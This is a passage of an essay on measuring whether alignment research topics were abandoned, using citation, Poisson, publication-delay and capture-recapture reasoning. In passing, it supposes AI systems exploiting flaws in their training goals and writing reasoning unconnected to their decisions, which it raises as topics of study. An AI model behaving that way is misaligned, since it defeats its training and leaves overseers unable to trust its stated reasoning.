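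There is still good reason to trust direct citation more than co-citation. Klavans and Boyack checked the groupings against the reference lists of papers with at least 100 references, assuming that people who write such papers know which earlier work belongs together. Direct citation did much better than co-citation. They concede that this test used citations to judge citation-based methods, but another team reached the same conclusion about co-citation using text similarity. Many of the 44% of fronts that "died" were probably never abandoned, although these figures don't show how many.

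### Work that moves out of the search area

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses citations to get around renaming. It tests whether AI systems can spot small research directions that later become important. Because researchers often rename or rephrase a direction as it matures, the test determines whether a direction had grown in 2024 by counting the papers that cited its early work, regardless of the terms those papers used.

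Publication counts miss work that moves outside the corpus being counted, a problem Zhou and colleagues call scope migration. Their example is contrastive pretraining, in which a model learns by comparing unlabelled examples. Among papers on self-supervised learning with convolutional neural networks, an older design used mostly for images, the method grew from one paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers, and then fell to seven out of 664 in 2024. Zhou and colleagues explain that researchers had started using it with transformers, a newer design, so their work was no longer in the corpus.

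The count plausibly fell, but the exact size of the fall from 65 to seven is doubtful because Zhou and colleagues found the 2023 papers by matching text and the 2024 papers by following citations. They argue that this difference didn't create the fall, because the same procedure recorded about a tenfold rise for some other research directions. That shows the procedure can detect growth, but not that following citations finds as many papers on contrastive pretraining as matching text would have.

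Something similar could easily happen in alignment. Suppose someone studies how AI systems exploit flaws in their training goals, but collects only papers on agents that play simple video games. If researchers start studying the same problem in language models, the count collapses even though more people than ever are working on it. Repeating the count in a wider corpus would help check for this. Zhou and colleagues found a similar case in research on training models across many devices without pooling the data. They rejected one method as an emerging direction in a corpus limited to deep learning, but accepted it in a broader one, where its growth was steadier.

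### Can renaming rescue any topic?

A sceptic could complain that with enough ingenuity, people can find a living relative for any dead topic. By that standard nobody ever abandoned alchemy, since chemists also study how substances change. The complaint is a good one, and claims of continuity need some test that they can fail. There are four things to check:

- **Same problem.** The newer papers try to solve the problem that the older ones set out to solve.
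- **Overlapping people.** Some of those who worked on the topic under its old name now work on it under the new one.
- **Citation of the ancestor.** The newer papers cite the older ones, preferably for a result or method that they use.
- **Shared consequences.** A result in one line of work would change what people in the other believe or do.

Research continues a topic under another name only if it addresses the same problem, because a topic is a problem and not a group of people or a chain of references. Other signs, such as shared researchers and citations, are evidence that the problem is the same. Shared researchers are the easiest sign to check and the easiest to overrate. Chain-of-thought monitoring continues Lanham's topic without Lanham's name on it, and a decision theorist who takes a job testing chatbots is no longer working on decision theory in that job. Citations can be mere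 courtesy, and they can disappear once an idea becomes common knowledge, even in work that relies heavily on it.

It is better evidence that two lines of research share a topic if the same finding would affect both. For example, evidence that models' written reasoning had nothing to do with their decisions would seriously undermine both Lanham's proposal and chain-of-thought monitoring. By contrast, a discovery about how to make o1 better at mathematics might not help anyone supervise answers that people can't check.

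A sceptic can still reply that "the same problem" can be described so broadly that every problem counts as continuing, and most of the cheating probably happens in choosing that description. Klavans and Boyack describe research communities that studied graphite or carbon nanotubes and moved to graphene when it became available. They continued their problem if it was how thin layers of carbon behave, but may have abandoned it if it was how to make better nanotubes. The best protection is to write down the problem from the older papers before looking for a successor, and to keep to that description afterwards.

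It also helps to specify whether the claim is about a name, a team or a problem. In 2024 the compilers listed the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" as inactive. A reader objected that the whole team had gone, not just its name. One of the compilers replied that others in the community were still pursuing the team's agenda, and the reader agreed.

Anyone who claims that a topic was renamed should count papers under the new name in both years, not only the later one. Suppose papers under the old name fall from 20 to 2 a year, while papers under the new name rise from 30 to 40. Citing only the 40 would hide a fall in the combined count from 50 to 42, because 30 papers a year already used the new name. If the researchers behind those 30 kept up their output, at most 10 of the 18 missing papers can have moved to the new name, and the other 8 still need an explanation.

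## Small groups that publish rarely

Some alignment topics have so few researchers that the publication count can halve or drop to zero by chance, even if everyone is still working, publishing openly and using the topic's old name. Finding a few people still at work doesn't settle whether the field has abandoned the topic, because a handful of researchers sometimes continue for decades after the rest of a field has given up.

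### How few people some topics have

The 2025 list from Arb Research includes several theoretical topics of this size.

| Topic | Estimated FTE | People named | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 1 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 8 | 10 |

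Research on tiling agents is about how an agent could build a smarter successor, or become one, and have good reason to trust it. Researchers working on heuristic explanations try to predict when a neural network will do something extreme by reasoning about its mechanism rather than testing it on many inputs. Those working on natural abstractions are trying to develop a theory of how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's.

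One person can account for much of a count this small. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten agent foundations outputs but is not among the eight people named for the topic. If Wyeth had spent the year on something else, the list might have been 40% shorter even though all eight were still working on the topic.

The learning-theoretic agenda depends mainly on two people, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Kosoy's funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes their two-person group, CORAL, which wants to hire a third researcher. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, but this request raised nothing. That is a bad sign for the group's growth, but it doesn't mean that Kosoy and Appel stopped their research.

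A reader who looked only at forum posts could have wrongly concluded that work on Kosoy's agenda had stopped. In May 2026, the newest post on Kosoy's forum page was eleven months old. That post, from 25 June 2025, announced the paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which then appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, according to the reference list of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The 2026 paper also cites Kosoy's original statement of the agenda.

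Other work has put the group's ideas into practice. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel use, is a theory of how an agent should learn and decide when it can't settle on one probability for each outcome and has to prepare for the worst of several. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent of this kind. In four simple gambling problems, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when both started from the same hypotheses, as the theory predicts. It could also learn in problems where the ordinary assumptions fail.

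Arb Research names only Abram Demski for tiling agents. He reported on the work in *Understanding Trust project update* in January 2026. Demski had taken on four mentees the previous spring, and two of them became coauthors of a paper on when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. A second paper dropped the assumption that self-modification is a special kind of action with known effects, and allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. The group still met weekly, and Demski had funding for 2026 and was seeking more for 2027.

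New people are also learning to do this sort of research. Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations project, began with four fellows, and Altair writes in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the main external results were forum posts and a website. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five talks by a later group of fellows for January and February 2026. One talk takes a proof that capable agents must contain a model of their world and extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of that world. These talks will add to a publication count only if the fellows write them up.

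These researchers also have places to meet and work. Besides the small conference that Iliad planned for March 2026, ILIAD's *Announcing ILIADIII: AENEID* invited applications for a gathering of more than 100 people in Berkeley that August, on alignment with a mathematical focus. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes Sequent, an organisation that plans to work on alignment theory, including learning theory and heuristic arguments. Announcements and plans are weaker evidence than finished research, but they still suggest continued interest, since people rarely organise conferences on a subject they have abandoned.

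### What chance does to a small count

Suppose a topic averages four papers a year, and a paper is equally likely to appear on any day. The chance of a paper on a given day is then 4 in 365, and the chance of a year with no papers is (1 − 4/365)³⁶⁵, or about 1.8%. If we divide the year into ever smaller intervals, this figure approaches e⁻⁴, where e is about 2.718.

The same reasoning gives the chance of any other number of papers. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k papers in a year is:

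P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. This formula is the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With an average of four, it gives a 1.8% chance of no papers, 7.3% of one and 14.7% of two. So in about 24% of years the count is half its average or less, although nothing about the research has changed.

Someone following ten topics of this size should expect two or three to show such a fall every year. The chance that at least one does is 93%, so anyone looking for a topic that appears to have collapsed will nearly always find one. In the invented example used earlier to calculate the probability of abandonment, counts halved for 30% of active topics. For a topic with four papers a year, chance alone produces most of that 30%.

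Falls are even more likely after an unusually productive year, which is when people are most likely to be paying attention. If the topic happens to produce eight papers one year, there is a 63% chance that it will produce four or fewer the next.

Gaps in publication are also common. A topic that averages one paper a year has a 37% chance of producing none in a given year, and a 5% chance of producing none in three consecutive years chosen in advance. The chance of a three-year gap somewhere in a decade is 26%, which is usually the more relevant figure because people usually notice a gap first and choose the years afterwards.

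As a rough rule, a gap in publication becomes surprising once three papers would have been expected in that time, because the chance of seeing none is then e⁻³, or about 5%. This takes nine months for a topic that averages four papers a year, and six years for one that averages a paper every two years.

Adding together the counts from several years makes a real decline much easier to see. The table compares a topic that still averages four papers a year with one whose average has fallen to two.

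| Observation | Chance if the average is still 4 | Chance if the average is now 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 papers or fewer in one year | 24% | 68% |
| 10 papers or fewer in five years | 1% | 58% |

If a group's average output has halved, a single poor year is less than three times as likely as it would be with no change. Five poor years together are more than fifty times as likely, which is much stronger evidence of a decline but takes five years to collect.

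### Bursts, illness and new jobs

The Poisson model assumes that papers appear independently and at a steady average rate. Neither assumption is safe for a small group, and most of the ways they fail make false alarms more common.

Authors often publish in bursts. Demski wrote a post every day in November 2025 while attending Inkhaven, a writing residency, so a monthly count of his posts would have fallen sharply in December. A researcher may also hold back several results until they make sense together. If a topic still averages four papers a year but they always come out in pairs, the chance of a year with two or fewer rises from 24% to 41%. If all four come out together, the chance of a year with none rises from 1.8% to 37%.

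One person's circumstances can also change the average rate. If one author writes all the papers on a topic and is ill for half the year, the expected number drops from four to two. If a hundred authors contribute equally, the same illness lowers the expected number by 0.5%. An illness or a new job can also reduce an author's output for two or three years in a row. The 5% figure for three years without a paper is correct only if the years are independent, so it is too low for an author who may be away for the whole period.

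A job change doesn't always interrupt a researcher's work. Demski announced his departure from MIRI in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* and then published work on tiling, funded by grants and donations. Kosoy is both a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel and CORAL's research lead, and describes the research for both roles as the same.

Some researchers publish more regularly than the Poisson model assumes, so a gap in their output is stronger evidence of a change. If a group has published one paper a year at the same conference for ten years, a missing paper is a good reason to ask what happened, which is easy to do with a group of two or three people.

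Small topics produce more false alarms than large ones because their publication counts are unreliable, but they are also easier to abandon. When one researcher does most of the work, the topic can end within a month if that person decides to leave.

### How slowly fields fade

Large topics seldom disappear suddenly. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (Attaccalite and Barland, 2012) measured the share of physics papers on each of 28 topics, such as spin glasses and superconductivity. The typical topic spread within a few years and then declined over decades.

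Attaccalite and Barland explain this with a model from population biology. Let P be the fraction of scientists working on a topic and K the number it can support, which depends on how many discoveries, grants and citations are still to be had. Then:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

dK/dt = −sP

The first equation describes people joining quickly while there is room, and the second describes them using up the opportunities as they work. Since r is much larger than s, the topic grows fast and shrinks slowly, and it can shrink without anyone declaring it finished.

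Topics that peaked before 1995 had an average lifetime of about 25 years, compared with ten years for later topics. Lifetime here means the time a topic's share takes to fall to roughly 37% of its former level. Attaccalite and Barland do not consider this firm evidence that science has sped up, because their data are noisy and they could fit only the start of the decline for recent topics.

These figures are shares of all physics papers. A 25-year lifetime means that a topic's share shrinks by about 4% a year, but the total number of physics papers was doubling every 16 years, which is growth of a little over 4% a year. A typical older topic therefore went on producing about as many papers each year while its share decayed. With a ten-year lifetime, the number of papers would fall by half in about 12 years.

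Alignment is much younger than condensed matter physics and may not behave the same way. But if topics normally fade over many years, a sudden drop in publications on a small topic is more likely to come from a local cause, such as chance or one person's new job, than from a whole community losing interest at once.

### Long silences that ended

Some papers attract hardly any attention for decades and then become famous. Anthony van Raan named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. One of his examples was a 1986 paper on supergravity that physicists ignored for about ten years, until string theorists found a use for it. He also found that papers neglected for twice as long were less than a sixth as common.

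In 2015 Qing Ke and three colleagues looked for the same pattern in 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They added up how far the actual citations fell below the line each year, dividing each gap by that year's citations if there were any. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations in its first 20 years and 20 citations in the 21st scores 190. The scores showed no clear gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so delayed recognition seems to be a matter of degree.

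One of the highest scores went to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, which introduced what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Its citations rose sharply only around 2002, although statisticians had used the method for most of the intervening century, usually without citing Pearson. These studies are good evidence that a long quiet period doesn't prove an idea is finished. But because they count citations to single papers and not research on topics, they can't show whether anyone was working on the idea in the meantime.

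A few groups kept working on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not do certain tasks efficiently, such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. It is usually said to have ended the subject until the 1980s, but Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that this account was too simple. Some researchers had already turned to other problems before the book came out.

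Those who continued to work on neural networks included Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron was a forerunner of the networks that later transformed image recognition. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers, which the proofs about one-layer networks did not rule out, and many people returned to the subject. In 1975 it would have been correct to say that most AI researchers had dropped neural networks, but wrong to say that nobody was working on them or that the subject was finished.

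When neural networks came to dominate machine learning, researchers who used older methods faced the same choice. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. It scored each scientist's persistence from 0 to 100 by how closely the text of their new papers resembled that of their earlier ones.

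The more persistent scientists published more but had less influence. After 2013, an extra ten points of persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. Fading interest in their topics explained only about a fifth of the difference in citation rank. Researchers who stay with an unfashionable approach may therefore be more visible in paper counts than in citation rankings.

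These results reflect changes in method as much as changes in topic. A researcher who began applying deep learning to an old problem would score as less persistent, even though in the sense used here they had kept the topic and changed the method.

In the same data, the number of these scientists who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of the drop comes from the sampling, because Bao and colleagues added new authors only until 2012. Most of those who disappeared had published little before, and how closely they had kept to their earlier work did not predict whether they would leave. Some may also have published elsewhere.

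### Cold fusion

A surviving group can also keep working after its field loses interest and never be proved right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed. By the end of the year a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unconvincing, and most physicists dropped the subject.

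A small community kept working on cold fusion. Its members have held international conferences since 1990 and started their own journal in 2007. Many of them now call the subject "low-energy nuclear reactions", so a search for "cold fusion" would miss some of their work. A count of papers in the main physics journals would show a collapse and leave out the research that continued to appear at the community's own conferences.

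Both counts would be correct. A few researchers still work on cold fusion, but this doesn't refute the claim that physics as a field gave it up, which is about what nearly all physicists do and what their departments and funders support. As in the invented example where nineteen of a topic's twenty researchers left, it is best to report both facts.

Renewed work on an idea by outsiders does not necessarily mean that researchers in the field have changed their minds about it. A team funded by Google ran experiments on cold fusion for several years without accepting the idea, and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence for it.

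CORAL has two researchers working on the learning-theoretic agenda. That is enough to refute a claim that nobody works on it, but it is little evidence of what other alignment researchers think of it. Showing that the field abandoned the agenda would require evidence that a larger group once worked on it and left.

The fact that a few people stayed also doesn't show whether they are right. Neural networks in 1975 and cold fusion in 1995 would have looked much alike to someone counting papers: early excitement, a published case against the idea, a collapse and a few stubborn groups. Better computers and training methods later made neural networks successful, but cold fusion still has no experiment that sceptics can repeat.

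### Topics that never woke

Stories of revival make persistence look more promising than it is, because people rarely write histories of topics that never revived. Suppose 200 topics shrink to a few researchers each, and four later revive. If historians write about those four and one famous failure, a reader who knows only these five cases might conclude that 80% of neglected topics recover, when the true figure is 2%.

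Ke and colleagues avoided this problem for papers by starting with all 22 million, including those hardly anyone ever cited. Doing the same for topics would require a list of quiet topics drawn up before anyone knew which would revive. Without such a list, the example of neural networks is a good reason not to call a quiet topic dead, but it gives little reason to expect the topic to revive.

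## Publication delays and gaps in the indexes

A count can miss a topic's latest papers because they haven't been published yet, or because they were published somewhere the index doesn't cover. Delays mostly affect counts for the last two or three years, which are the years people look at to judge whether researchers have abandoned a topic.

### From notes to a journal

Suppose a researcher proves a theorem in decision theory in January 2024. At first it exists only as notes that a few colleagues have read. The researcher explains it in a forum post in June, puts the full proof on arXiv in October, and submits the paper to a journal in January 2025. If the journal takes 18 months, the paper comes out in July 2026. A forum search dates the result to 2024, a journal search dates it to 2026, and neither finds anything dated 2025.

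A paper can take years to appear in a journal. MIRI released *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares on theories of rational choice, in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. Conferences tend to be quicker. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* appeared in conference proceedings the year after its forum announcement.

In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals and measured the time from submission to publication. They also collected results from earlier studies, some of which found longer delays than they did.

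| Field | Average delay in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 9 | Björk and Solomon's sample |
| Food science | 11.8 | Earlier study of 14 journals |
| Business and economics | 18 | Björk and Solomon's sample |
| Statistics | 22.3 | Earlier study of six journals, figure for 1999 |
| Econometrics | 22.8 | Earlier study of seven journals |

Alignment theory probably belongs near the bottom of this table. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) puts mathematics, computer science and economics among the slow fields, and those are roughly the fields whose journals would take a paper on agent foundations. The figures leave out time lost to rejections, because each journal counts from the date it received the paper. Review times varied far more between papers in the same journal than between journals or fields, so a field's average is a poor guide to when a particular paper will appear.

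Authors cause some of the delay. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) attributes much of the lag in economics, especially for the slowest papers, to authors who take a long time over revisions. A theorist busy with a new result may put off revising the previous paper, so the journal count could be low because the research is going well.

Preprints avoid most of this delay, but many of them never reach a journal. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) tried to match 744,583 arXiv preprints to journal articles in the Web of Science, a large citation index, and succeeded for 63.7%. Some of the rest were too recent to match, and others had changed their title or authors too much. Even so, a count based only on journals would permanently miss many papers.

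The choice between counting preprints and counting conference papers also matters for research on new AI models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old language models were when studies evaluating them came out. The median age was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 for journal articles and 509 for conference papers. Peer review explains only part of the difference, since the models in the journal articles were already a median of 299 days old when the journals received the manuscripts. The three groups contained different papers, so the gap doesn't measure any single paper's delay. But someone who counts only conference papers should expect to see a new line of research on models most of a year later than someone who counts preprints.

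### Why the latest years look low

Right truncation is the undercount of recent years that results from these delays. Suppose researchers write 20 papers on a topic every year. The index includes 50% of them by the end of the same year, 80% a year later and all of them after two years. Someone who searches at the end of 2026 will find this:

| Year | Papers written | Fraction indexed so far | Publication count |
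|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 2025 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 2026 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

The count seems to have halved in two years, although nothing about the research has changed. The simplest check is to wait a year and run the same search again. At the end of 2027, the count will be 20 for 2025, 16 for 2026 and only 10 for 2027. The dip will have moved forward with the date of the search, which shows that it is false, because a real dip would stay in the year when it happened.

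Anyone who can't wait can divide each count by the fraction of papers that the index should include by now:

Estimated papers = publication count / expected completeness

Dividing each year's count by the fraction of that year's papers already indexed gives 16 / 0.8 = 20 for 2025 and 10 / 0.5 = 20 for 2026. The fractions have to come from saved results of earlier searches. If a search at the end of 2022 found 9 papers from that year, and the same search now finds 18, the index was half complete for 2022 when the year ended.

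The correction goes wrong when delays change. Suppose the index gets slower and by the end of 2026 includes only 35% of that year's 20 papers. The count is then 7, and dividing by the old figure of 0.5 gives 14, a fall of 30% that never happened. Conversely, if researchers write only 14 papers in 2026 but the index has sped up and already includes 70% of them, the count is about 10. The corrected figure is then about 20, as usual, and the correction hides a real fall of 30%.

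Publication delays change in both directions. Björk and Solomon report an earlier finding that the average review time at five leading economics journals rose from 8.7 months to 20.7 between 1970 and 1999. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reported that the median wait for a first decision had dropped from 51 days to 38 in two years at one of its journals, and from 37 to 29 at another. These drops are a small part of the total delay, but they show how quickly an editorial board can change the pattern of delays that a correction relies on.

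Dividing a count by the index's completeness also does little for small topics. If a topic averages four papers a year and the index includes half of them by December, the expected count is two, and the Poisson formula gives a 13.5% chance of finding none, compared with 1.8% for a complete index. Dividing a count of zero by 0.5 still gives zero.

Many people avoid the problem by leaving out the latest years. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million articles, warns that, as a rough and cautious rule, the most recent two years "may be materially incomplete". Leaving them out is safe, but it loses a lot of information in a field as young as alignment. Someone following the rule in December 2026 could say nothing about changes since the end of 2024.

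Some people count papers by the date of journal publication rather than the date of writing. These counts fall when the delay before publication grows, though not when it stays constant. If the delay grows by a year over two years of submissions, those papers come out over three years, and the annual count is a third lower during that time. A new six-month embargo at a company would cause a similar temporary gap. In economics, where the delay grew by a year over nearly three decades, this effect would have lowered the annual count by only about 3%.

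### A fall in alignment papers that came from old reading lists

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found a false decline in their own data on alignment research and identified its cause. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, they collected several thousand documents on alignment, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. The number of forum posts per year kept rising, but the number of arXiv papers showed a "dramatic drop-off" after 2019.

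Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the fall in papers on their graph came from gaps in their sources, although alignment researchers could plausibly have stopped writing papers and moved to the forum. They had started from a bibliography that dated from 2020, then added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. A list from 2020 can cover 2018 well but can't include anything from 2021, and the additions had not made up the difference, so the gap grew sharply from 2020 onwards.

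A classifier was used to look for the missing papers. It was trained to tell the 707 alignment papers apart from 1,679 other papers that they cited, then applied to every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Keeping those that scored above 75% added 4,621 papers. With these included, the fall disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

The wider search shows convincingly that the reading lists caused the apparent fall, but it is weaker evidence of how fast alignment research grew. The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore accepted papers that the original lists would have left out. If a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of the unrelated papers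 in a section, and the number of unrelated papers grows from 2,000 to 10,000 a year, its mistakes grow from 100 to 500 a year, which raises the count even if the amount of alignment research stays the same.

Kirchner and colleagues also downloaded the forum posts for their analysis on 21 March 2022, so their figure for 2022 covers less than three months. Anyone who read it as a full-year figure would wrongly infer another collapse.

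### What an index never includes

The *Shallow review* grew from about 200 links to 800 in two years partly because its compilers "looked harder". According to *Methodology*, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, every paper by about 120 safety researchers, posts from the two main forums, and several people's lists of links. They could easily miss a paper on decision theory in a philosophy journal if its author wasn't one of the 120 and didn't mention AI safety. The compilers say that leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

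Each edition also covers 30 November to 30 November, so a paper from December 2024 belongs to the 2025 edition. This matters when comparing the list with a calendar-year count for a topic that has only four or five papers.

Georgetown's data have different gaps. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, its public tool for following research trends, says the tool excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract because Chinese policies had made Chinese-language publications hard to obtain. Earlier versions of the underlying corpus covered these publications better, so comparing a count from an old version with a current one could show a fall in Chinese research when only the coverage had changed.

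Even among the articles in its corpus, ETO has no abstract in any language for 51%. If one of these articles has an English title, the classifier must classify it from the title alone, and a title like "Cheating Death in Damascus" does not suggest a connection to AI.

ETO tested its AI safety classifier against articles that its staff had labelled by hand. The classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall), and 73.1% of the articles it selected were about safety (its precision). The missed articles and the wrongly included ones partly cancel out in the overall count. Of every 1,000 articles selected, about 731 are about safety, and since those are 79.8% of the true total, the true total is about 916. The count for AI safety as a whole is therefore only about 9% too high, but recall could be far lower for one unusual topic within it.

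ETO also built its classifier partly from rules that look for particular words in titles and abstracts, so it will probably miss a larger share of relevant papers as researchers adopt new terms.

### New rules and closed databases

In October 2025 arXiv changed how it handles review articles and position papers in computer science. A position paper argues for a view and doesn't need to report new results. *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's notice, says that both kinds of paper must now pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. According to 404 Media, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules more than a change of policy. Either way, papers that moderators used to let through can now appear late in a publication count or be missing from it.

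The rule could affect conceptual alignment topics more than experimental ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared on arXiv about three months before the notice, and moderators might well have treated it as a position paper. Suppose a topic has 20 arXiv papers a year, of which 8 are position papers. If position papers have to wait a year for a decision and half are rejected, the count falls from 20 to 12 in the first year and then recovers to 16, even though the researchers write just as much as before. An experimental topic with no position papers would show no change, so the rule could also make conceptual work appear to decline relative to experimental work.

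Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, whereas a university email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). A topic that depends on students could lose some preprints as a result, although a student whose supervisor posts on arXiv should have little trouble.

The limit that arXiv introduced on 1 October 2026 is less likely to matter for alignment. According to Avasthi (2026), each person can submit two papers a month and have three under consideration, and rejected papers count towards the total. Few alignment researchers submit that many. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports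 that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers that October. One month can't show what would have happened without the limit, but the record total makes it hard to blame the limit for a collapse in any topic.

The growth of arXiv has a bigger effect on a topic's share of papers. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). A topic with the same number of papers in both months would have lost about half its share of arXiv. Avasthi writes that submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over the same period, so the topic's share of that section would have dropped by more than 80%.

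Counts can also fall because a database closes. Microsoft stopped updating Microsoft Academic Graph, which many studies of science relied on, at the end of 2021, and Meta shut down Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers, in July 2025. ETO lists Papers with Code as one of its five sources, along with OpenAlex, the usual replacement for Microsoft's database. When a source closes, an index normally keeps the papers it already has but receives no new ones from that source. If an index adds 40 papers a year on a topic, and 10 of them come only from the source that closes, the annual count falls to 30. Overlapping sources, like ETO's, reduce the loss because another source will often supply the same paper.

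A count of forum posts can miss newer work when a community moves to another site. From 2015, many people working on agent foundations posted their results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had set up. The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. A search of the old site would show years of activity and then almost nothing, even though discussion was moving to a busier site.

Dead links usually reduce the counts for older years more than for recent ones, because old pages have had more time to disappear. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. If a topic had 20 posts in 2013 and has 12 now, and 38% of the old posts are gone, a search finds about 12 for each year. Link decay therefore tends to hide a real decline, and it is probably not the cause of a falling count.

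### Lists that people compile years later

A list compiled long afterward tends to keep the work that succeeded. Suppose researchers wrote 30 papers on a topic in 2016, nothing came of it, and by 2026 they write only 2 a year. A historian listing important alignment research that year might include 2 of the 30 old papers and both new ones. The topic would then look small and steady, although it had been large and nearly everyone had left it.

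This survivorship bias can hide abandonment completely, and it is most likely to do so for the topics that researchers abandoned most thoroughly. If the historian includes none of the 30 papers, the list shows no early peak and no later fall, so nobody reading it would ask what happened to the topic.

Selecting papers by their citations can create a false decline. Suppose 20 papers on a topic appear every year, and half of them reach 50 citations after about five years. A list of papers with at least 50 citations would include 10 from an early year and perhaps 1 or 2 from last year. The topic would appear to be declining, as would every other topic on the list.

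Lists compiled at the time are the best protection against survivorship bias. The 2020 bibliography that misled Kirchner and colleagues about later years is quite good for earlier ones, because its compilers couldn't know which topics would last. Old editions of the *Shallow review* are useful for the same reason. To find abandoned topics, it is better to start from an old list and follow each entry forward, because working backwards from a recent list finds mostly survivors.

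### Estimating how many papers two searches missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many fish in a later catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for papers if two searches look for them in different ways.

Suppose a keyword search finds 30 papers on a topic, a search through citations finds 24, and 12 of the papers turn up in both. The citation search found 12 of the 30 keyword papers, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the papers on the topic, then its 24 papers are 40% of the total, and the total is 60. With n₁ and n₂ for the number of papers in each search and m for the number in both:

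N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

The searches found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different papers between them, so they both missed about 18. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard 95% interval for the total number of papers runs from about 42, which would mean the searches missed nothing, to about 75.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, so that a paper found by one is no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This is rarely quite true, because famous papers are easy to find by any method. Suppose a topic has 100 papers, 40 of them well known and 60 obscure. The keyword search finds 24 of the well-known papers and 6 of the obscure ones, and the citation search finds 20 well-known papers and 4 obscure ones. If the searches are independent within each group, about 12 of the well-known papers turn up in both, and probably none of the obscure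 ones. The searches again find 30 and 24 papers, with 12 in common, so the estimate is again 60, although the true number is 100. When the same papers are easy for both searches to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

The estimate is too high when papers that are easy to find with one search are hard to find with the other. If the keyword search covers mostly conference papers and the citation search mostly forum posts, they might have only 4 papers in common, and the formula would give 180. The estimate is also too high when the searches define the topic differently. Silva and Oduro found 3,172 possible safety papers, with a 27.3% overlap with Roytburg and Miller's list. Those figures would imply more than 11,000 safety papers, but most of that total would be an artifact of the two teams' different definitions of safety.

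Capture–recapture is most useful here for comparing years. Suppose the two searches found 30 and 24 papers in an earlier year, with 12 in common, and 15 and 12 in a later year, with 3 in common. The number of different papers found fell from 42 to 24, a fall of 43%. But the estimated total is 60 in both years, (30 × 24) / 12 for the earlier and (15 × 12) / 3 for the later, which suggests that researchers are still writing as many papers and both searches have become worse at finding them. If the later searches had 6 papers in common, the estimate for that year would be 30, which would suggest a real fall in the number of papers written.

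An overlap of 3 is too small to settle the question, since one more shared paper would lower the estimate from 60 to 45. Combining several years or running a third search would help. If well-known papers lower both years' estimates by the same proportion, the two years can still be compared, even though both totals are too low.

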